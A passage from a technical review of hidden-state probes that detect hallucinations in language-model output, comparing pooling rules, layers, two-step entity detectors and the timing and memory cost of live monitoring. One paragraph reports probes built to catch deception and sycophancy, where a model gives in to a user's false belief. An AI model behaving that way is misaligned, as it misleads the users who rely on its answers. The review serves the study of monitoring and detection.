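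In the onset paper, Itkin measured how long detectors that use the same features take to react. With thresholds set to average one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the recurrent detector took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations it caught, and a linear one took 31. Both caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Since half of all spans in RAGTruth have five words or fewer, many would end before the alarm. A detector with stronger token scores could react faster, but there is no comparable measurement for hidden-state probes on this dataset.

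Learned smoothing also reduces false alarms but misses more errors. *External Observers May See More Clearly* adds a conditional random field, a model that learns how likely each label is to follow another, to a recurrent network that reads hidden states. On answers from the small model SmolLM2, the addition raised precision on the first tokens of hallucinated spans from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. The conditional random field picks the most probable labelling of the whole answer, so it also needs the complete answer before it can label any tokens.

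### The first token of a hallucinated phrase

Smoothing treats all the tokens of a span alike, but they are not equally easy to detect. Snel and Oh compared each position within RAGTruth's hallucinated spans with faithful tokens, using answers from Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, though this result varied a lot between answers. For later tokens, every signal they tried had an AUC only slightly above 0.5.

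Some of that advantage may come from the token's position at the start of a phrase. A model usually has more options for the next token there than in the middle, whether or not the phrase is true. Many of the faithful tokens in the comparison come from the middle of phrases, which would make any first token stand out. Comparing first tokens of hallucinated phrases with first tokens of supported ones would separate the effect of position from that of hallucination.

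Snel and Oh used only output probabilities and left hidden states to future work. Their finding, like Gabriel and Wang's first-token measure, is therefore compatible with that of Orgad and colleagues, who used hidden states and found that the last answer token has an advantage in short answers.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found the same first-token pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's short answers to TriviaQA. Entropy at the first answer token predicted correctness nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens was a much worse predictor.

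They also gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, so much of the answer is evidently decided at its first token.

First tokens also scored higher in one hidden-state test. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, a small network reading SmolLM2's hidden states had an AUC of 0.900 for the first tokens of hallucinated spans and 0.716 for the later ones. But each figure measures how well the network separated one class from all other tokens, so it could raise the first figure by learning to recognise the start of a phrase. The spans average 12 tokens, and the later ones include words like "of" and "the", which could lower the second figure. The test doesn't score the last token separately, so it cannot show whether that token would do better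 than the first.

The choice of layers mattered little in this detector. It uses the ten attention and feed-forward outputs where the average states of faithful and hallucinated text differ most in direction. Ten outputs chosen at random gave a higher F1 on first tokens (0.44 against 0.35) but a lower AUC (0.854 against 0.900).

CORTEX's smoothing will erase a high score that appears only on the first token of a phrase. With p = 0.993, a single token with a raw score of 0.99 among tokens at 0.1 ends up below 0.01. This kind of smoothing suits probes whose scores stay fairly high throughout a phrase. For entropy, a better model would give the first token its own label, so that one high score could mark the start of a span even when later scores are low.

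## Finding the entity first, then pooling over it

To find entity boundaries in live text, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a separate probe at Goodfire. Their first probe marks the entities in an answer, and their second judges each entity once it is complete. (They built the pair to trigger corrections during reinforcement learning, which cut hallucinations by 58% with the probes running.)

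The model was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and the prompts came from LongFact++. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the entities in each answer and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the entity counted as unverifiable. This gave nearly 5 million entities from 76,849 answers. The average answer contained 65, of which 15 were unsupported.

### Marking the boundaries

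The localisation probe is a small transformer that reads Gemma's hidden states at layer 20. It compresses each state to 128 numbers and passes it through four layers of its own, where each token can attend to the 256 tokens before it. For each token, it then estimates the probability that the token belongs to the same entity as the previous one.

Suppose an answer contains the words "In June 1987 Margit Holberg left Oslo". The correct labels would be these:

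| Token | In | June | 1987 | Mar | git | Hol | berg | left | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same entity as previous token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each run of 1s, extended by one token to the left, is an entity. The 0 at "Mar" separates the date from the name. If the labels only recorded whether a token was inside an entity, the date and the name would merge into one entity.

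Taken literally, the scheme misses one-token entities such as "Oslo", which never get a 1 and so look like ordinary words. This may not matter much, since entities in long answers usually cover several tokens.

A linear probe on single tokens would probably perform poorly on this task because the right label depends on the surrounding words. "June" can begin a date, a person's name or the title of a book.

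### Judging the finished entity

The classification probe takes the hidden states of the entity's tokens at layers 20 and 30, so a five-token name gives ten vectors. It rescales each vector to a standard size and pools them all with 16 attention heads. A linear layer and a sigmoid turn the result into the probability that the entity is unsupported.

With 2,048 internal dimensions, this sounds much more complex than the attention pooling described at the start. But after the rescaling, the only nonlinear step before the sigmoid is the one that sets the attention weights. The trained matrices therefore multiply out to

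raw score = Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢ (uₖ · xᵢ), with aₖᵢ = exp(rₖ · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rₖ · xⱼ)

Here k runs over the heads, i runs over the entity's tokens at both layers, and xᵢ is a rescaled state. Each head has two lists of weights, uₖ for scoring a state and rₖ for setting how much that state counts. The probe is the sum of 16 simple attention probes, so one head could give the most weight to a surname and another to a year.

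Each head's weights add up to 1 across all tokens and layers combined, so a head can draw mostly on layer 20 for one entity and on layer 30 for another. Each layer has its own learned rescaling, which helps the heads treat the two layers differently.

### Layers 20 and 30

Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, so layers 20 and 30 are at 42% and 63% depth. Obeso and colleagues' rule of using the layer at 95% depth would have meant layer 45. In describing the probes, Prasad and colleagues don't explain the choice of layers 20 and 30 or compare them with other layers.

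Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, swept ten depths of the same model on short texts. One probe judged whether supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. Another read the last prompt token of PopQA questions and predicted whether the model would get at least one of six answers right. These are the AUCs at seven of the ten depths:

| Layer | 12 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
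|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 25% | 38% | 44% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 88% |
| Supplied answers | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.949 |
| Questions only | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.915 |

Both probes do best at layer 24, between Prasad and colleagues' layers 20 and 30. Performance changes little around the peak, and even layer 42 scores only about 0.02 lower. If entities in long answers behave similarly, layers 20 and 30 are sensible choices, but a late layer would have worked nearly as well.

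### What the two steps catch

On held-out answers, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini supplied the entity boundaries. Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as decently well calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated probe, 70% of entities with a score of 0.7 would be hallucinated.

In use, the second probe has to work with the boundaries that the first one finds. Prasad and colleagues tested this setup with an untuned threshold of 0.7. On Gemma before any reinforcement learning, the average answer had about 17.5 unsupported entities, and the probes caught 10.9 of them, or 62%. They also wrongly flagged 1.2 of the roughly 46 other entities per answer, a false positive rate of 2.6%.

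The retrained model had similar results, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.61. Precision fell to 0.85 and recall to 0.56 when the system inserted corrections into the answer as the model was writing it.

A recall of 62% may look low next to an AUC of 0.94, but the strict threshold can explain it. If the scores of supported and unsupported entities follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

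recall = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate))

For an AUC of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 2.6%, the formula predicts a recall of 60%. The measured recall was no lower, so the localisation probe seems to miss few entities. The formula is also close for Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on LongFact++, predicting a recall of 68.5% at a 10% false positive rate, compared with a measured 69.7%. At the same 10% rate, an AUC of 0.94 would correspond to a recall of about 82%.

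This doesn't prove that the two-step design is better than Obeso and colleagues' single linear probe, which had an AUC of 0.894. The two studies used different language models and fact-checkers, and they treated unverifiable entities differently, since Obeso and colleagues counted them as hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues also had several times as many training answers.

### Why two steps, and what the wait involves

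Prasad and colleagues say they found in practice that splitting the task was critical for catching a high share of hallucinations. Their description of the probes includes no scores for a one-step version.

Finding the entities first should help, because a probe that scores every token has to detect checkable content and classify it at the same time. A classifier that scores only entities doesn't need the tenfold weight that Obeso and colleagues gave to entity tokens. It also needs just one label per entity, so it isn't trained to flag the harmless words before an error.

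The disadvantage is that the second probe can't correct the first probe's mistakes. If the first probe misses a name, the second never scores it. If the first cuts a citation in half, the second may score a fragment that is accurate on its own.

The verdict also comes later, because the monitor has to wait until the localisation probe gives a 0 to the token after the entity. A span-max monitor can raise the alarm at the first high score. The difference will often be small, because the word that makes a phrase false tends to come late in it, as in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

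Running the classification probe on unfinished entities could give an earlier warning. But Prasad and colleagues trained it on complete ones, and a partial name may look quite different.

When the probe flags a false name, the name is already in the text. A system could hold back each entity until the probe has scored it, which would delay the display by a few tokens. Prasad and colleagues instead let the model add a retraction or correction straight after the entity and continue from there. In their tests, the model wrote an answer up to a target length before the probes scanned it, so the tests don't show how such a monitor would feel to someone reading the answer as the model writes it.

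### Do learned weights beat simple rules?

Attention pooling is more complex than taking the mean or the last token, so it is worth using only if it performs better. Two studies from 2026 compare such pooling rules, but neither is a hallucination benchmark.

Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone, hedging and toxicity. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Each rule turned a passage into one vector, from which a linear probe predicted whether the passage had the property. These are average AUCs for nine of the rules over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

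| Pooling rule | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical windows | 0.780 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.770 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Tokens picked at random | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| Named entities only | 0.738 |
| First token | 0.502 |

Most of the average differences are tiny, and picking tokens at random did as well as reading the last one. The gaps were larger on six properties of medium difficulty, where the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Nearly every rule did well on the easy properties, and every rule failed on the hardest ones.

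Reading only the named entities came 16th because names carry little information about whether a passage is hedged or academic. That result isn't evidence against pooling over entities in a hallucination probe, since a fabricated name is itself the error the probe is meant to detect.

The attention-weighted rule in this benchmark appears to use the model's own attention rather than weights trained for the task, so its tie with mean pooling is weak evidence about learned pooling.

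Agarwal also reports that the results hardly depend on the layer, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between layers. These correlations cover all combinations of pooling rule and property, and some properties are far easier to detect than others at every layer. That alone would produce a high correlation even if the order of the rules changed from layer to layer, so the correlations don't show that a builder can choose the layer and the pooling rule separately.

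Bajwa and Poesio did train their attention pooling. They compared it with the mean and the last token on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using probes for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The best rule depended on where the evidence was:

- **High-stakes conversations.** The evidence is spread over the whole text. On conversations unlike the training data, the mean had an AUC of 0.774, attention 0.755 and the last token about 0.69.
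- **Sycophancy.** The replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and only the end shows whether the model gave in. A last-token probe did best on new material, with an AUC of 0.879, and the probes that used the mean did worst.

Attention pooling did not rank first on any of the four test sets that differed from the training data. It ranked second on the high-stakes conversations and in the top three on sycophancy, where in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user. Attention pooling is therefore a reasonable choice when the builder doesn't know where the evidence will be. When the builder does know, a simple rule can do at least as well. The small lead of attention pooling in DRIFT is consistent with this.

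Of these texts, the sycophancy replies are the most like short factual answers, because a single word decides whether the reply is right. It is harder to predict which part of an entity will be wrong. In a false citation, for example, it could be the author, the year or the journal. This unpredictability is a better reason to use learned weights than anything in these two studies.

### Train and score with the same rule

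Taking the maximum can fail badly if the probe was never trained for it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear probe to the last token of each text, then scored new texts in two ways. One used the last token, as in training. The other applied the same probe to every token and kept the highest score. As a third option, they averaged the hidden states and refitted the probe to the averages. The table shows the AUC for the last token and the change with each alternative:

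| Task | Model | Last token | Maximum, same probe | Mean, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

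The maximum lost in all six cases. The mean, for which they had refitted the probe, stayed within 0.016 of the last token.

Taking the maximum can go wrong when a probe is applied to positions it wasn't fitted to. Suppose a probe fitted only at the last token gives raw scores of 1 to false answers and −1 to true ones there, but happens to give the word "the" a score of 3 wherever it appears. Every answer that contains "the" then has a maximum of at least 3, whether it is true or false.

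These results don't show that the maximum is a bad rule. Sadeghi and Becker point out that they never fitted a probe to all the tokens, and that such a probe might have done much better. Obeso and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training and scoring by using the maximum within each span for both.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found the same failure in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on the last token classified simple statements, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", moderately well or better when applied to that token. They did worse when applied to every token, with the highest-scoring class at any token used as the prediction.

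The paper uses such results to argue against last-token probes in general and for reading the signal where a statement becomes true or false. Orgad and colleagues' results on exact answer tokens support this argument. The drop over whole sentences is weaker support because the probes were applied at positions they had not been trained on. One of these, a three-class probe, did about as well as the paper's own method when the probe read only the last token.

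### Letting the probe find the telling token

Training a probe on every token normally requires a label for every token. Multiple-instance learning treats the text as a bag of tokens and needs only one label for the whole bag. An answer is labelled hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated token, and correct otherwise. The probe must learn from these labels which tokens are hallucinated.

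The method in *The Trilemma of Truth*, called sAwMIL, does this in three stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on bags, so that at least some tokens in each positive bag score high and all tokens in negative bags score low.
2. Score every token in the positive bags. Label the highest-scoring share as positive and all the other tokens as negative.
3. Discard the bags and train an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels.

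In the second stage, a token can become positive only if it belongs to the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia", so the builder must know where that part begins in every training example. This is easy with templates but much harder with free text, where it means finding the exact answer.

The paper trained one such classifier for true statements, one for false ones and one for statements that are neither. The third class contains statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even though they could abstain, which is a problem for detecting fabricated names. The sAwMIL probe did about equally well on last tokens and on whole sentences, and it transferred better to new topics than the last-token probes.

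HaMI, a detector by Niu and colleagues, doesn't need entity boundaries because it trains on the highest token scores in each reply. It keeps a tenth of the reply's tokens, rounded down, plus one. Its best version also scales the hidden states by how well several sampled answers agree.

Without the sampled answers, HaMI beat Azaria and Mitchell's last-token network in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.023 on average. Sampling improved the score by about the same amount again, but it requires generating more answers and comparing their meanings.

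*Max-pooling Network Revisited* retested HaMI and found a smaller benefit on short answers. It also includes the most direct comparison of pooling rules for hallucination detection. Its own detector passes each token's state through a small trained layer to get 256 features, takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and feeds the results to a linear classifier. A second version differs only in taking the mean instead of the maximum.

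These are AUCs averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. The short answers come from four question sets:

| Rule | Short answers | LongFact, up to 256 tokens | LongFact, up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, Orgad and colleagues' probe | 0.854 | 0.641 | 0.712 |
| Last token, Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.857 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| HaMI without sampling | 0.857 | 0.695 | 0.772 |
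| Mean of features | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| Maximum of features | 0.888 | 0.771 | 0.833 |

On short answers, HaMI without sampling only matches the last-token network, so selecting tokens gained nothing. On long answers, it leads by almost 0.08. This would make sense if the last state covers a short answer well but contains little information about an error several hundred tokens earlier.

The maximum beat the mean in all 12 tests on short answers and all 6 on long ones. According to the paper, the mean did worse because averaging weakens the training signal. If only s of the T tokens contain evidence for a feature, they contribute only s/T of the average, and the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. The maximum sends the whole gradient to the strongest token, which makes the gradient's squared length larger by a factor on the order of (T/s)², or 400 for 5 informative tokens out of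 100. The derivation assumes that the remaining tokens contribute nothing, and a larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better probe.

Max pooling did well only because it came after the small trained layer. Taking the maximum of the raw hidden states instead lowered the average on short answers from 0.888 to 0.862, below mean pooling. Mean pooling scored almost the same in either order. This supports the earlier warning against taking an entry-by-entry maximum of raw states. The trained layer can learn features for which a high value on any one token is informative.

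The maximum was part of this detector's training from the start, which explains why this comparison seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker's.

### Too many errors for one label

The scores on long answers are less reliable than those on short ones because of how the long answers were labeled. GPT-5 mini judged each long answer as a whole, using only its own knowledge. That may be why it flagged only 35 of Llama-3.3-70B's 981 longer training answers. Gemini, which checked entities one by one, found an average of 15 unsupported entities in each of Gemma's long answers. Llama-3.3-70B is a much larger model and had different instructions, but it seems unlikely that 96% of its answers contained no error.

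Stricter labels would cause a different problem. In Prasad and colleagues' data, 23% of entities were unsupported. If errors were independent, the probability that an answer with 65 entities had no unsupported ones would be 0.77⁶⁵, or about 1 in 24 million. Real errors cluster in difficult topics, so some answers would have no errors, but probably few. Nearly every bag would be positive, and multiple-instance learning would have hardly any correct answers to learn from.

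Shorter bags, such as single sentences, would help. By the same arithmetic, about 46% of sentences with three entities would contain no errors, so a probe could still learn something from sentence labels. Labeling sentences would also take less work than labeling every name and date if a fact-checker could stop at the first error in each sentence.

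## What each choice costs in time and memory

The amount of computation a probe adds has little to do with how long its score takes to arrive. At 20 milliseconds a token, a 500-token answer takes about ten seconds to generate, so a linear probe on the last token does almost no computation but gives its score only after those ten seconds. A much larger probe on the first few tokens can do thousands of times more arithmetic and still give its score almost at once.

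### Why small probes take longer than their arithmetic

A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiply-adds for each token. A linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers does 4,096, about one two-millionth as many. A probe with 8 million parameters would add about 0.1% to the model's computation.

A probe takes a larger share of measured time than of arithmetic, because starting a calculation and moving its inputs take time however little arithmetic follows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would need a tool, such as a calculator, to complete a task. The probes read the last prompt token at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had 135,168 inputs and needed about 1/59,000 of the arithmetic the model does for one token, but it took 0.35 ms. Models typically take 5 to 50 ms to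 generate a token, so the probe took 0.7% to 7% of that time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had five times as many inputs but took twice as long.

Reading every layer therefore adds little time to a linear probe. In these tests, it also raised the AUC by 0.024 to 0.033 over the middle or last layer alone, whichever was better, but a sweep of all the layers might have found a stronger single layer.

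The fixed time per prediction matters more when the probe runs often. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) describes a classifier that detects when a reasoning model has started repeating itself. Each prediction took about 5 ms for all three models tested, although their hidden states ranged from 1,536 to 4,096 numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 39 ms per token, so running the classifier on every token would add 13% to generation time. Running it once per chunk of about 32 tokens reduces this to an estimated 0.4%, but can delay a warning by 1.25 seconds, the time the model takes to write a chunk.

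*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a hallucination detector that analyses activations over a sliding window of tokens. Shorter windows gave higher AUCs but required more evaluations. The best compromise was a window of about 25 tokens, which the model generates in half a second at 20 ms per token.

### A probe built into the serving software

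A probe can score every token with little extra computation if it runs inside the software that serves the model. SingProbe, a safety monitor from the Chinese company Ant Group, runs this way and scores the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination at each token. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads one shallow, one middle and one deep layer of the model. It joins the three states and passes them through an attention block and a linear classifier. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has 8.13 million parameters.

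SingProbe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.47% on Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters. For a model that takes 20 ms per token, that would add less than 0.1 ms per token. The test used prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, with between 1 and 32 requests running at once.

When the probe also read the prompt, the time to the first token rose by 0.86% to 2.25%. The upper figure is mostly noise, since its standard deviation over eight rounds was 4.86 percentage points. When the probe ran only during the answer, which should not affect the first token, the measured time still changed by −1.91% to +1.14%. The true increase is probably closer to 1%.

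Using more layers improved accuracy modestly. The AUC for hallucinations was 0.775 with the final layer alone, 0.796 with three layers and 0.799 with eight. Cui and colleagues chose three because each further layer makes the probe larger and slower. They did not try a single middle layer, so some of the gain from three layers may come simply from no longer relying on the last one. Low overhead also doesn't make the score reliable, as the AUC averaged 0.727 over seven datasets on answers that Ling-3.0-flash wrote itself.

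The more accurate probe that Obeso and colleagues built uses add-on weights that may change the text the model generates. Keeping the text unchanged requires running the original model to generate it and the modified model to process it, which roughly doubles the computing.

### What a larger probe adds

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, timed five probes of increasing complexity. Llama-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage could not answer, and another model judged whether the passage supported each answer. Every probe received the whole grid of hidden states, 32 layers by 96 tokens. The table gives AUCs on 5,000 test answers, along with the time each probe took once the hidden states were available:

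| How the probe combines the grid | AUC | Batched, ms per answer | One answer alone, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all layers and tokens | 0.744 | 0.15 | 1.66 |
| Mean over tokens, separately for each layer | 0.807 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| Attention across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 | 1.34 | 4.68 |
| Attention among all cells at once | 0.849 | 5.62 | 6.66 |
| Attention within each layer, then between layers | 0.858 | 2.59 | 4.02 |

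The batched figure is the time for a whole batch divided by the number of answers in it, which matters to someone checking a large archive. The last column shows the delay for a user waiting for one answer. For the simplest probe, this delay is 11 times longer than the batched figure.

Keeping the layers separate raised the AUC by 0.063 over the plain mean and took no extra time. Attention within and then between layers raised it by another 0.051 and added about 2.5 ms. With 3,072 cells, this two-stage attention compares about 296,000 pairs, 32 times fewer than the 9.4 million for attention among all cells. But the time for one answer was only 40% lower, again because of fixed overhead.

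Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds, so running even the slowest probe once at the end added only about 0.15%. Running the two-stage probe after every token would add 4 ms each time, or 20% if each token takes 20 ms to generate. The comparison doesn't include a probe that reads a single cell, so it doesn't show how much of the grid was worth reading. In tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a single-cell probe usually beat a plain network that read the grid.

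Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared pooling with attention on other tasks, mainly detecting toxic prompts and the sentiment of short texts. Their probes combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. The simplest uses a fixed mean or maximum, the second learns a weight for each token and layer, and the third uses full self-attention. These are the results for toxic prompts with Llama-3.2-3B:

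| Probe | F1 | Time per prompt, ms | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.4 | 6.50 |
| Fixed pooling | 0.735 | 29.7 | 6.50 |
| Learned weights | 0.805 | 30.9 | 6.75 |
| Self-attention | 0.845 | 40.3 | 6.97 |

The probe with fixed pooling added 3.2 ms, although it has only about 3,000 trained weights. Most of this time presumably goes into handling the states from every layer. Using learned weights instead took just 1.2 ms more and raised F1 by 0.07. On film reviews, self-attention raised accuracy only from the 94.1% of fixed pooling to 95.2%, so how much attention helps depends heavily on the task.

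The self-attention probe runs once per prompt and adds 14 ms, which would be 0.14% of a ten-second answer. It appears to slow the model by half in the tests because each test generated only one token after reading the prompt.

To compute their learned weights, Meyoyan and Del Corro first compress each token's score into the range from −1 to 1, so one token can count at most e², or about 7.4, times as much as another. In a 500-token text, no token can receive more than about 1.5% of the total weight. That may be enough to detect a toxic tone throughout a prompt, but it would dilute the signal from a single false date. Attention pooling without this limit can put nearly all the weight on the date.

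### Memory during use and during training

A live probe doesn't need to keep old hidden states. For mean pooling, it can store a running total and a count, and for maximum pooling just the highest score so far. Attention pooling with one learned list of weights q also works this way. For each new token, the probe computes uₜ = exp(q · hₜ) and updates two sums:

N = u₁p₁ + … + uₜpₜ

D = u₁ + … + uₜ

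The pooled score is N/D, which is exactly the score the probe would get if it kept every state. Probes that use self-attention between tokens need more memory because they must store some information about each earlier token.

Training is different, since builders often save the hidden states so that they can try many probes without running the model again. One number takes two bytes at the usual precision. The full grid in the tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues therefore takes 32 × 96 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 24 MB per answer. By the same arithmetic, saving less of the grid would take much less space:

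| States saved | Per answer | For 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 8 KB | 78 MB |
| All 32 layers, one token | 256 KB | 2.4 GB |
| One layer, 96 tokens | 768 KB | 7.3 GB |
| All 32 layers, 96 tokens | 24 MB | 234 GB |

A layer sweep at one token fits easily in a laptop's memory, but a search over layers and tokens together is too large for many laptops. Long answers from large models need far more memory. Storing the states at every layer and token of one 1,000-token answer from Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and states of 8,192 numbers, would take 1.3 GB.

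Saving hidden states also takes time. It substantially slowed generation in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of how these states change as models reason. The stored files came to about 3 TB, and the whole process took weeks to months. Salehmohamed and colleagues don't time this step separately. Their total is generation time plus probe time, so any extraction time is either already in the 4.33 seconds or missing, and the 0.15% overhead covers only the classifier. Training linear probes while the model processes the text avoids storing the states.

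### When the score arrives

Suppose a model takes 20 ms per token and is writing the name "Margit Holberg" as "Mar", "git", "Hol" and "berg". When the model picks "Mar", that token has no hidden state yet. The model first has to take "Mar" as input and pass it through the layers, which it does anyway to choose the next token. The score for "Mar" therefore arrives while the model is working out "git". If all layers take equally long and the probe itself takes no time, the schedule in milliseconds is this:

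| Token | Model picks it | Score from a layer at 50% depth | Score from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| git | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Hol | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| berg | 60 | 70 | 80 |

In general, if each token takes time t and the probe reads at depth d (0.5 for halfway), the score for the nth token arrives at

t × (n − 1 + d)

Reading at half depth saves 10 ms compared with reading at the end, and 9 ms compared with reading at 95% depth, as Obeso and colleagues' probe does. This small saving requires software that runs the probe partway through the forward pass. If the software returns all the states at the end, the scores for all layers are available at the same time.

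Waiting for later tokens takes much more time than the choice of layer can save. Entities in long answers are typically five tokens long, and the wait from the first token to the last is 80 ms. For a 13-token entity, it is 240 ms. A two-step probe that needs the next token to confirm that the entity has ended adds another 20 ms. Waiting for the last token of a 500-token answer takes about 10 seconds, a thousand times what the choice of layer can save.

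All these times scale with the model's time per token. At 5 ms a token, the 500-token answer takes 2.5 seconds and the choice of layer saves 2.5 ms. At any speed, reading one token later adds the time of one full forward pass.

How much a delay matters depends on who or what uses the text. Someone who reads four words a second spends 250 ms on each word, so waiting for the end of an entity is hardly noticeable. The text also appears faster than people read, so a warning about a name in the third paragraph will usually appear before the reader gets there. A verdict on the whole answer comes after the reader has seen about 40 words. Software that acts on each word as it appears doesn't have this extra time and may need to hold back a few tokens.

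A probe that reads only the prompt doesn't have to wait for the answer, but DRIFT's AUC was 0.044 higher on average when it also read the answer. A short answer of 10 to 17 tokens takes only 0.2 to 0.34 seconds to write, so for trivia questions that gain is usually worth the wait, unless the system needs to stop a wrong answer before the user sees any of it.

### When a separate model reads the text

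The choice of layer affects speed more when a separate model reads the text for the probe. That model can stop at the probed layer without changing the result, because later layers cannot affect the hidden state the probe uses. Those later layers don't need to be in memory either. The model that generates the text has to run all its layers to choose the next token, wherever the probe sits.

*Grounding Probes* uses such a reader to check whether finished answers follow from their source documents. The reader processes the source, the question and the answer in one pass, and a linear probe then scores the average state of the answer's tokens. Four readers were tested:

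| Reader | Depth of the probed layer | AUC | Time for one pass, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 0.879 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.884 | 119 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0.888 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 0.894 | 198 |

These times appear to cover complete forward passes. Stopping at the probed layer would cut the largest reader's time from 198 ms to about 120 ms without changing its scores. If the probe were at 95% depth, stopping there would save only about 10 ms. Switching to the smallest reader saves more time than stopping early at either depth, and lowers the AUC by only 0.015.

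Token position hardly affects the time here, because the reader model processes all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Saving 80 ms makes little difference to a user who has already waited 10 seconds for a 500-token answer. It matters more to an operator who checks millions of answers, because it removes about 40% of the reader model's computation.

Cutting off the upper layers does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Meyoyan and Del Corro cite SentriLlama, which is the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model cut off at a chosen layer, with a classifier attached. It classified 95.8% of film reviews correctly, slightly more than their best probe on the full model. But running a separate model takes extra memory. In their timing tests, adding a separate safety model raised peak memory from 6.5 GB to between 8 and 23 GB, while none of their probes needed more than 7 GB in total.
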